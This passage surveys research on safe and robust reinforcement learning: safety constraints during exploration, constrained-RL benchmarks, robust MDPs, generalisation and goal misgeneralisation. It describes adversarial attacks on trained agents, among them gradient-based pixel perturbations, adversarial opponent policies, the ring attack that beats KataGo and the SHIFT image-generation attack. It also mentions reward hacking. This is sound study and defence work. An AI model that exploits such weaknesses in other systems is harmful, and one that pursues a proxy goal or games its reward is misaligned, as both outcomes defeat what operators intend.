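With α at 0.25, a robot can use up at most a quarter of its remaining margin, h, at each step, so the margin never runs out. If h starts at 4 metres, it may fall to 3, then to 2.25, then to about 1.69. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays inside it, and control engineers call such a set "forward invariant". When the policy proposes an action that breaks the rule, the system solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest correction that makes the action comply.

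To apply the rule, the controller must predict sₜ₊₁, which again requires a model. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) learned one from a million recorded steps before the agent began to practise. They trained several networks to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and widened the safety margin accordingly. When no action satisfied the rule, the controller could relax it, at a heavy penalty. On three simulated walking and running robots with speed limits, the method led to fewer violations than three standard methods, including two Lagrangian ones, but some remained.

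As is typical with a learned model, the mathematical guarantee here applies to the model and carries over to the robot only as far as the model is accurate. The million recorded steps also had to be collected first. A model can hardly predict what happens near a hazard unless some of its data come from near one, so learning a model in advance moves part of the risky exploration to an earlier stage.

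### Why exploration needs prior knowledge

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an agent without a model has to learn what is safe by trial and error, so it may be unsafe early on. Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty. Suppose a warehouse robot comes to a door it has never opened. The door could lead to a shortcut or to a stairwell, and everything the robot has observed so far is consistent with both. If it opens the door and finds the stairwell, it will have an accident, but if it never opens the door, it can never use the shortcut that may be there.

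*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a result of this kind for a simpler setting, in which a learner repeatedly makes the same sort of choice. The learner starts with some options it knows are safe. Suppose that even perfect knowledge of those options would not establish that any other option is safe, and that the best safe option lies outside them. Then any learner that is guaranteed, with high probability, to be safe in every round falls short of the best safe option by at least a fixed amount c* per round. Its total shortfall, or regret, over T rounds is at least T × c*. If the shortcut allows two extra deliveries a day, the robot will be at least 2,000 deliveries behind after 1,000 days.

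The proof does not depend on rewards or neural networks, so the same bound would apply to a person in the robot's position. People usually have more information, such as a sign on the door or experience of other buildings.

Researchers have given agents several substitutes for that experience. One is to assume that the world is smooth. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the unknown dynamics belong to a class of well-behaved functions, with a known bound on how sharply they can vary. If the robot has found that taking a bend at 1 metre per second is safe with room to spare, it can use such a bound to work out that 1.1 metres per second is safe too, and so expand what it knows step by step. The assumption excludes sudden changes, such as a stairwell behind a door.

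Another substitute is a prior belief about how the environment might behave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, used one to keep an agent out of places it could not leave, like the bottom of the loading ramp. They proved that imposing this requirement exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Their agent instead keeps a lower bound on its safety above the required level. This bound is quick to compute but sometimes rules out safe exploration.

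A third option is to give the agent a policy that already meets the safety limits with some margin. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent with such a policy can explore with zero violation, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Its total shortfall in reward grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, the agent can still keep its total violation below a fixed bound. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to agents with several goals, and to limits on single steps as well as whole episodes. Its example of a suitable starting policy is a cautious, rule-based controller for a self-driving car.

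Exploration is possible because policy B costs 10, which is 15 below the limit of 25. If the worst possible shift costs 100, the robot can try something completely unknown on one shift in six, because 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 100 = 25. The algorithms in these papers explore more cleverly, but "zero violation" still means that the *expected* cost stays within the limit. The cost may be 100 on the shift when the robot tries something new. Li and colleagues' limits on single steps are also limits on expected cost. Both sets of proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, which is unrealistic for a robot that steers by camera.

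### What happens in experiments

In OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019), which became the field's standard test, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards that add to its cost. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, kept the format, and the customary cost limit is now 25. Three recent sets of experiments test how well agents stay within such limits.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on industrial planning problems, such as running power stations and scheduling production in chemical plants, rather than on robots. A conventional solver can find the best possible answer to most of these problems, so the researchers could measure how far the agents fell short. A problem counted as solved if some algorithm came within 35% of the best reward and kept its constraint-violation score below 25. Eight safe-RL algorithms between them solved five of the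 eight settings in the main comparison, failing at blending raw materials and at two versions of production scheduling. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a learned penalty weight with a trust region, kept within the violation limit most often, in five settings. CPO did so in four, and two algorithms did so in only one.

The solver met every constraint, so the limits could be met. But it was given the equations of the problem, whereas the agents had to learn by trial and error. Ramanujam and colleagues blame the failures on the shape of the problems, in which a small change in an action can start a different production task and suddenly break several limits. The number 25 is also hard to interpret here, because in one of the scheduling problems the cost adds the number of breached stock limits to the size of the corrections that the simulator made to the agent's orders.

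Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and measured the share of episodes with no violations, a test that the coin-tossing robot would fail. They trained SB-TRPO and ten other methods for 20 million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. On a speed-limit task with one simulated robot, essentially all episodes were free of violations under both SB-TRPO and CPO, and the two methods earned similar rewards. Driving to goals among hazards was much harder. With the simplest robot, CUP earned an average reward of 7.2, but only 15% of its episodes were violation-free. SB-TRPO earned 2.4, and 68% of its episodes were violation-free. CPO reached 86%, but its average reward was −1.5, worse than standing still. No method came close to 100% on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

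They also tried a limit of 15 for the other methods. On the easier tasks, these methods used the extra allowance and became much less safe, without earning much more reward.

The largest comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. They wrote a simulator that runs on graphics processors and used it to train seven safe-RL methods, plus ordinary PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran each combination ten times, for 500 million steps per run. A "win" in the table below means the highest reward among methods that stayed within the limit of 25.

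| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | learns a price | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | learns a price with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the limit | 8 | 71% |
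| FOCOPS | restricts the size of each update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

Ordinary PPO, which maximises reward alone, stayed within the limit on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level and on none at the hardest. Subtracting the cost from the reward worked on 88% of tasks at the easiest level but only 25% at the hardest, which supports the concern about fixed penalties. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method, but it was often too cautious to win. When Tomilin and colleagues varied its limit, tightening it from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

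These percentages refer to average costs over 128 test episodes, so a robot that chose policy A on slightly less than half of its shifts would count as safe.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training, for four of the methods at the easiest level. They took the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, averaged it over all of training, and divided it by the limit. Time spent under the limit did not cancel out time spent over it. On this measure, a robot that alternated between A and B would score 0.3, even though its average cost is exactly 25. P3O, the method with the most wins, had the most violations on nearly every task. On the task of training a simulated humanoid to walk within a speed limit, it scored above 1, so its average excess was larger than the limit itself. Three of the four methods broke the limit at some point on that task, but all four were within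 it by the end, so a test of only the finished policies would not have detected these violations.

PPO-PID had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any, which suggests that a better-controlled penalty reduces the overshoot. But on two navigation tasks, every method had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

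In most of these experiments, the agent received exact measurements of its own body and of the hazards around it. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four methods camera images instead, the agents learned something useful on only three of eight tasks, and on those three they earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the safety limit. On the other five, even ordinary PPO, which ignores the safety limit, learned no useful policy, so those tasks were too hard to learn from images even without a safety constraint.

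## How small a disturbance can make a trained agent fail?

Most of the safety experiments took place in simulators that reported everything exactly and whose physics never changed. A real warehouse robot has to cope with a smeared lens, a worn motor and a floor that gets slippery when it rains. Researchers who study robustness therefore judge a policy by its return under the worst disturbance within a stated range, and look for the policy that does best on that measure:

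max_π min_U J(π, U), with U in 𝒰

J(π, U) is the expected return of policy π under disturbance U. The uncertainty set 𝒰 contains every disturbance that the designer wants the agent to withstand. As in the survey by Xu and colleagues, U can alter observations, actions, dynamics or rewards. Altered rewards harm the policy only during training, since a policy with frozen weights no longer uses the reward.

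### What caution costs

Suppose the robot can take a ramp or a level route. The ramp gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot tips over and receives −50. The ramp's mean reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The level route always gives 3, so an ordinary agent takes the ramp.

If the engineers estimated the 0.1 from a few dry days and think the true chance of tipping over could be as high as 0.2, the robust agent plans for 0.2. The ramp's mean is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the agent takes the level route. On average, the robot earns 1 less per trip than it would on the ramp if the true chance is 0.1, which is a quarter of the ramp's mean, and 5 more if the true chance is 0.2.

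A small worst-case risk is also enough to make the robust agent avoid the ramp. If the chance of tipping over is p, the ramp is worth 10 − 60p, which drops below 3 once p passes 7/60, or about 0.117. Setting the top of the range at 0.12 would therefore make the robot as cautious as setting it at 0.2. The calculation ignores how likely the top of the range is.

A distributionally robust MDP can take account of that if the designer has some idea of the odds. Suppose the chance of tipping is 0.2 on wet days and 0.1 on dry ones, and at most one day in ten is wet. The mean return is 4 on dry days and −2 on wet ones, so the worst-case mean is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4, and the robot takes the ramp. Xu and colleagues report that this formulation generally gives less cautious policies.

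### Planning for trouble everywhere at once

The ramp example involves a single decision. A robust MDP extends the idea to long sequences of decisions. The designer knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities and rewards, and wants the policy that performs best in the worst case within that set.

This problem is NP-hard for an arbitrary set because uncertainties in different places can be linked. For example, a robot's route might pass through ten bays, of which a cleaner mops exactly one each day. The worst bay to mop depends on how the robot plans to drive through all ten, and the best way to drive depends on which bay is wet. An ordinary MDP has no such links, so a planner can work backwards from the goal and settle one state at a time.

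The usual solution is to assume the links away. Under "(s, a)-rectangularity", the disturbance for each pair of state and action is independent of the disturbance for every other pair. The planner can then settle one state at a time again:

V(s) = max_a min_P [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′) V(s′) ], with P in 𝒰(s, a)

V(s) is the worst-case value of state s, and 𝒰(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for taking action a in state s. The planner starts with a guess for V and applies the formula to every state repeatedly until the values converge. The resulting policy assigns one action to each state. A weaker assumption lets the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not those for different states. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random.

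The drawback of independence is that the set now includes combinations that cannot happen. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of slipping in a dry bay and a 10% chance in a wet one. With one wet bay, it has an 18% chance of slipping at least once on its way through all ten. But the robot plans for the worst case in the rectangular set, where all ten bays are wet and the chance is 65%.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a small grid world with a reward for reaching one corner and a penalty for entering certain cells. With a fairly large uncertainty set, the standard robust algorithm produced an agent that avoided the penalty cells but never tried to reach the corner. This is the best policy in the worst case, but it leaves the agent of little use for its task.

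Some researchers use sets that keep a limited number of links between states. These sets are less pessimistic but harder to compute with. Xu and colleagues call the choice of structure an open problem.

### Training against an adversary

A robot that steers by camera has far too many states for this kind of planning. Deep RL instead searches for harmful disturbances by trial and error, often by training a second network that gains whatever reward the agent loses. In RARL, a 2017 method, this adversary pushes the agent's body with forces of limited strength. In ATLA it alters the agent's observations. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library of 17 robust algorithms with a common interface, describes both methods as two learners training against each other, so that the agent practises most where it is currently weakest.

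Deciding how strong the adversary should be is hard. The agent learns nothing from an adversary that is too weak, or from one so strong that the agent never completes the task and gets no useful reward. Schott and colleagues add that the right strength varies from place to place. An agent can recover from a hard push on open ground, but the same push on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible. The agent should then learn to take another route, but training fails if there isn't one.

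They therefore limit the adversary by the damage it does. Each attack must leave the agent able to recover at least a fraction α of the gap between the best return without attacks and the best return under the worst attack. If a route is worth 10 undisturbed and −10 under the worst attack, an α of 0.3 rules out any attack that makes it worth less than −10 + 0.3 × 20 = −4. With this limit, the agent in the grid world went to the corner again. They report that, with neural networks, intermediate values of α gave better robustness over a wide range of disturbances than training at a fixed strength.

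The standard model for altered observations is the state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary may show the agent any s̃ within ε of the true state s, while the environment continues from s. Some loss is unavoidable. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 20 centimetres, walls at 0.9 and 1.3 metres can both appear to be 1.1 metres away, and a policy that uses only the current reading must act the same way in both cases. Memory helps, because a robot that was two metres from the wall a moment ago cannot now be 0.9 metres from it. One version of ATLA gives the agent memory.

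Smoothness regularisation needs no trained adversary. It subtracts a penalty from the usual training objective:

J(π) − β E[ max_s̃ D( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) ) ], with s̃ within ε of s

D measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when the observation changes from s to s̃, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If small changes to the observation can't alter the agent's action much, a small attack can't do much harm at any one step. For some methods of this family, researchers can prove a lower bound on the return under attacks of a given size. But a heavy penalty makes it harder for the robot to learn cases where a small difference in what it sees should change what it does, such as at the edge of a loading dock.

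### From altered pixels to adversarial opponents

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in 2017, that altered observations can defeat trained agents. Huang and colleagues took policies that played Atari games, trained with three different RL algorithms, and changed the images by the fast gradient sign method:

õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L)

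Here o is the true image and L measures how far the network's output is from the action it would normally choose. The gradient ∇ₒL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises L, and the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. This attack substantially lowered the agents' scores.

Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up across many pixels. An Atari agent typically receives an image of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. Suppose one of its outputs is a weighted sum of those pixels, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.004, about one grey level in 255. If every change pushes the sum the same way, the output moves by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 0.28. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel out, and the output typically moves by about 0.003, 84 times less. A real network is more complicated,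 but it often behaves like a weighted sum when the changes are very small. Wu and colleagues also note that the sensitivity is greatest for inputs with many dimensions.

This attacker must modify the agent's input directly. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues showed that an attack can work without that access. They had simulated humanoids play physical games against each other, froze one player's policy, and trained its opponent to make it play badly. The opponent could only move its own body, which disturbed the dynamics of the frozen player's environment.

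However, those humanoids played worse than people would. Perhaps they were easy to defeat only because they were not very good.

### The Go program that loses to a bad player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. It picks each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better the more it searches. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it could only make legal moves.

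Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It exploited a quirk in when KataGo chooses to pass, which a simple rule can fix. They added the rule and trained a second attacker, which found a deeper weakness. KataGo misjudges whether large groups of stones that form a ring are safe from capture. This attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it used ten million search steps per move. Several other top Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

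The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A lack of skill cannot explain KataGo's losses. Its average performance was far above human level, but its worst-case performance was below that of an amateur.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences against this weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the attacker has few options at each turn, the program is more skilled than it needs to be, and a person can explain the defence to a novice.

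KataGo's developer had already adopted one of them, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. Some people suspected that KataGo misjudged large rings because its convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points first.

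The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each defended program. *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account by the research institute FAR.AI, also gives two of these rates, both for the December 2023 version.

| Program | Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | practice on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
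| KataGo, December 2023 | practice on attack positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | practice on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, modified | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defences worked against the attacks they were built for. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each new attacker. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the finished program, with only 26% of the computation that had gone into the program, and it found another version of the ring attack. These versions look much the same to a person and are equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to stop each one separately, without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

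The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against its equal may never reach the positions that would expose its error. They do not rule out that a larger transformer would do better.

The defences gave some protection. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the modified program's computation, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. An attacker that can train without limit against a frozen copy of the program also has an unusually large advantage. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning while under attack might be harder to beat.

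There has been no comparable test since. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that the best Go programs still lose to deliberately foolish play (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026), but this is an expert's remark, not an experiment. A month earlier the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin won with ordinary play, on terms that favoured him. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that in the second game he had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The match is better evidence of KataGo's normal strength than of its weak spot.

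### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Researchers have been developing defences against attacks on observations in the nine years since Huang and colleagues' paper. Mohan and colleagues compared several that clean up the observation before it reaches the policy. They tested six agents, on a simulated moon lander and a simulated motorway, in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with 600 episodes for each. In the table below, a score of 1 means that the agent did as well as it did with neither attack nor defence. Each score is an average over attack sizes from zero to 0.05, so the loss under the largest attacks is probably greater than the table shows. DQN is the deep Q-network, and SAC is a common algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The gradient attack takes one step, as in the formula above, or ten smaller ones.

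| Task and agent | Attack | No defence | Averaging recent observations | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, DQN | one step | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2.02 |
| Moon lander, SAC | ten steps | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, DQN | one step | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, SAC | ten steps | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Averaging the last three observations recovered part of the loss on the moon lander. On the motorway, the attacks barely affected the SAC agent, but averaging nearly halved its score. The detector lowered the score even more. It replaces any observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it classified as clean, so every false alarm leaves the agent acting on old information.

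High scores can also be misleading. One moon lander agent scored well above 1 under attack only because it had learned so little that random changes sometimes helped it. One motorway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, which suggests that its actions hardly depended on what it observed.

The attacks in this comparison targeted only the policy, not the defence in front of it. The KataGo results suggest that averaging would be less effective against an attacker trained to get past it.

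In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that defences against pixel noise seem effective mainly because the noise doesn't change what the image shows. Their attack, SHIFT, uses an image generator to produce a realistic picture of a situation different from the one the agent is in, such as a pedestrian crossing with no pedestrians on it. In the Atari game Freeway, an undisturbed agent scored 34.1. A well-defended agent scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under noise attacks, but 21.8 and 10.6 under two versions of SHIFT. In Pong, where scores run from 21 to −21, every defended agent scored −14 or worse when attacked at every step.

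Sun and colleagues' results are more mixed than their summary, which reports a loss of more than 50% against all known defences. The other of their two most advanced defences kept the Freeway score at 22.0 under one version of SHIFT, a loss of 35%, and at 31.0 when the attacker altered only a quarter of the images.

SHIFT also differs from the earlier attacks because it can remove the pedestrian from the image. An agent that drives on despite pixel noise has misread an image in which the pedestrian is still visible, but even a careful human driver would drive on if they saw only the image SHIFT produces. Smoothing cannot restore the missing information. The agent would need another sensor, or enough memory to notice that a pedestrian has vanished between one image and the next.

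### Are worst-case attacks realistic?

Engineers may reasonably doubt that these results matter to them, because an agent that fails under the worst possible noise may still cope well with ordinary dirt. SHIFT assumes an attacker who knows the agent's policy and defences, sees the true state at every moment and controls the camera feed. Few people could attack a warehouse robot this way, and dust does not settle in the most damaging pattern. In the calculation above, chosen changes to the pixels moved the output 84 times as much as random ones.

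But some ordinary disturbances affect an agent more than noise does. When Sun and colleagues rotated the Freeway image by one degree, the well-defended agent changed its action on 27% of steps, compared with 3% to 10% under carefully computed noise of up to 15 grey levels. A knock could easily tilt a camera by one degree. The defence had learned to remove noise, which rotation does not add.

Chen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on everyday disturbances, such as friction, sensor error, blur and delay, along with some adversarial ones. They tested their library under 273 disturbance settings. Their main comparison tested 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones under 220 of these settings, on a scale fixed by two reference scores for each task. Both groups got steadily worse as the disturbances became more severe. The robust algorithms did better on average at every level, but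 their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. An algorithm's stated purpose did not predict what it would be good at. For example, one designed for altered observations also came top for altered actions.

Delay was among the most harmful disturbances. On a simulated hopping robot, one of the strongest robust algorithms lost about two-thirds of its score when signals arrived late, because a robot that corrects its balance too late falls over. Changes to the robot's physics did even more harm. When several disturbances came together, as they would on real hardware, the strongest algorithms in the test scored less than half as much as they did without disturbances. Not all of these disturbances were small, and their effects varied. On a task that involved fitting a battery into a computer mouse, a robot policy kept 95% of its performance under the largest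 change in gravity but only 33% under the heaviest blur. Brighter or darker images barely reduced its performance, although they changed the pixels about seven times as much as the blur did. That policy had learned from demonstrations rather than reward, so such failures are not unique to RL.

Performance without disturbances was also a poor guide to robustness. On a simulated humanoid, the two policies that walked best stayed upright only about a quarter of the time when their actions were delayed. Two policies for opening a drawer with a robot arm performed the task equally well. One had trained under varied physics alone, and it exceeded its joint strain limit in every episode. The other had also learned to avoid actions whose safety it could not predict, and it stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

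## Why do agents fail in situations they did not train on?

A robot that copes with smeared lenses and wet floors in its own warehouse may still fail in a new one, even if its training scores were perfect.

### Training contexts and test contexts

Researchers study this problem using a contextual MDP, which describes a family of environments. Each environment has a context, c, which stays fixed during an episode and can affect the starting states, transition probabilities, rewards and observations. For the robot, c might stand for the layout of the shelves, the friction of the floor and where parcels must go. In many of the video games researchers use, c is just a random number from which the program builds a level.

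If J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c, the generalisation gap is the average training return minus the average test return:

Gap(π) = E_train[ J(π, c) ] − E_test[ J(π, c) ]

Suppose robot A scores 9 in its training warehouses and 6 in new ones, while robot B scores 5 in both. B has no gap between its training and test scores, but A does better in new warehouses. A robot that moves at random would also have no gap, because it does equally badly everywhere. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends judging agents mainly by their test return, which here is the score in new warehouses. The gap is useful as a second measure, for instance to an owner who would accept fewer deliveries if the robot's performance in new warehouses were closer to its performance in training.

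In the simplest of the three cases in the survey by Xu and colleagues, training and test contexts come from the same distribution. For example, a company might train a robot in 20 of its warehouses, picked at random, and then use it in the others. Generalising is still hard in this case because the 20 warehouses may not represent the rest.

In another case, the two distributions differ. The robot may move from a simulator to a real floor, or meet a new combination of familiar conditions. For example, it may have trained on dry floors by day and night, and on wet floors by day, but never on wet floors at night.

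The test distribution can also keep changing, as it does for a robot in a warehouse that reorganises its shelves every month. The robot must then notice each change and learn from it without forgetting what it learned before.

No algorithm can generalise in every family of environments. As Kirk and colleagues point out, it is easy to design a family in which training gives no information about what to do at test. If a green line marks the permitted route in every training warehouse but the forbidden route in the test warehouse, a robot that has learned the training rule perfectly will always take the forbidden route at test. Every remedy therefore relies on some assumption about what the contexts have in common.

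### Why a perfect training score can mislead

In supervised learning, a program that does well on enough labelled photographs usually does well on new photographs from the same source. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an RL agent that does well in its training contexts can do poorly in new ones, even when both come from the same distribution.

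Their simplest example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again about the same picture. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right label on the first guess, and a deep Q-network learns this. But when it misjudges a new picture, it gives the same wrong answer at every step, because its policy depends only on the picture, which hasn't changed.

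Suppose that, given its training, the agent should be 60% confident that a new picture shows a shirt and 40% confident that it shows a coat. If it always guesses the more likely label, it is right on the first guess 60% of the time and never right the other 40%. If it switches after an error, it needs an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses. With a reward of −1 for each wrong guess and a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of wrong guesses has a return of −10, so the expected return is −4 for always guessing "shirt" and −0.4 for switching. Both policies score 0 on the training pictures, so training does not favour switching.

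Switching requires memory. The best policy without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. Here it would guess "shirt" about 55% of the time and "coat" about 45%, and need 1.98 guesses on average.

Ghosh and colleagues extend this to RL in general. After limited training, many possible environments fit the agent's experience. Facing a new context is like playing a game in which someone secretly draws one of these environments at the start of each episode. They call this game an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is something the agent does not know about the world. If the beliefs about the possible environments are well founded, a policy's average return in this game equals its expected test return. The best policy for new contexts usually gathers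 information during the episode and adapts to it, even if each environment on its own is fully observable and requires no memory.

They also prove that a policy that is optimal in one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best test policy, which may even take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. For example, a robot zookeeper might have to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time. In training, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so looking through the windows is never the best choice. But if it misreads one new map in five, it would do better to look through the windows in new zoos.

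Agents can fail in new situations even if their networks make mistakes no more often than networks that label photographs. A mistake in RL can repeat for the rest of the episode, and an agent that makes no mistakes in training never learns to recover from one. More training contexts would also help, because they would reduce the uncertainty itself.

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the same 200 game levels and penalised them for disagreeing. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. On new levels, it beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO, unlike the combined policy, got worse at new mazes as it trained and ended below an untrained random policy. The researchers chose games known to have large gaps between performance on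 training levels and new ones, and they acknowledge that four policies are a crude substitute for all the environments that fit the data.

### How many levels are enough?

Those games came from Procgen, which grew out of an OpenAI game, CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* because the usual RL benchmarks tested agents on the environments they had trained on, which cannot reveal a gap between performance in familiar and new environments. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of the level. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, using a simple three-layer network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

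| Training levels | Simple network: training levels | Simple network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap between training and test scores below two points, and the simple one needed 16,000. About a third of the simple network's reduction in the gap came from a lower training score, so the gap is misleading by itself. Far more levels were needed in a maze game where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones, and the gap fell below one point only at 64,000 mazes.

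Cobbe and colleagues also found that standard techniques from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights, helped, and that adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more. This fits the guessing game, in which some randomness keeps the agent from repeating an error for ever. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can still fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

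*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. In almost all of the games, agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, beyond a certain point, adding training levels also raised the score on the training levels themselves, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers the training score. The researchers attribute the difference to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which acts as a natural curriculum.

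They also had agents play the levels in a fixed order, roughly as in Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games. Playing the levels in random order then showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

These results are old and do not measure what current agents can do. The networks were small, each agent learned a single game from scratch, and larger networks generalised better. But the number of training environments is still a practical concern outside games, because a warehouse company cannot build 10,000 warehouses the way a program can generate 10,000 levels.

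### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Even training on many levels may not help if they all share a misleading feature. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

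The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores badly on its own reward. It is also an intrinsic fault, because it can arise even when the reward is right.

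An incompetent agent would fall into a pit or get stuck. To separate the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and, on average:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is the agent's path through the environment, p_agt is the probability of that path if the policy is pursuing some reward function, and p_dev is its probability if the policy is a device, which follows a rule without pursuing a goal. In a small grid world, the calculated probability that the policy was pursuing a goal was 99.99% for one that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun is based on watching what the agents do.

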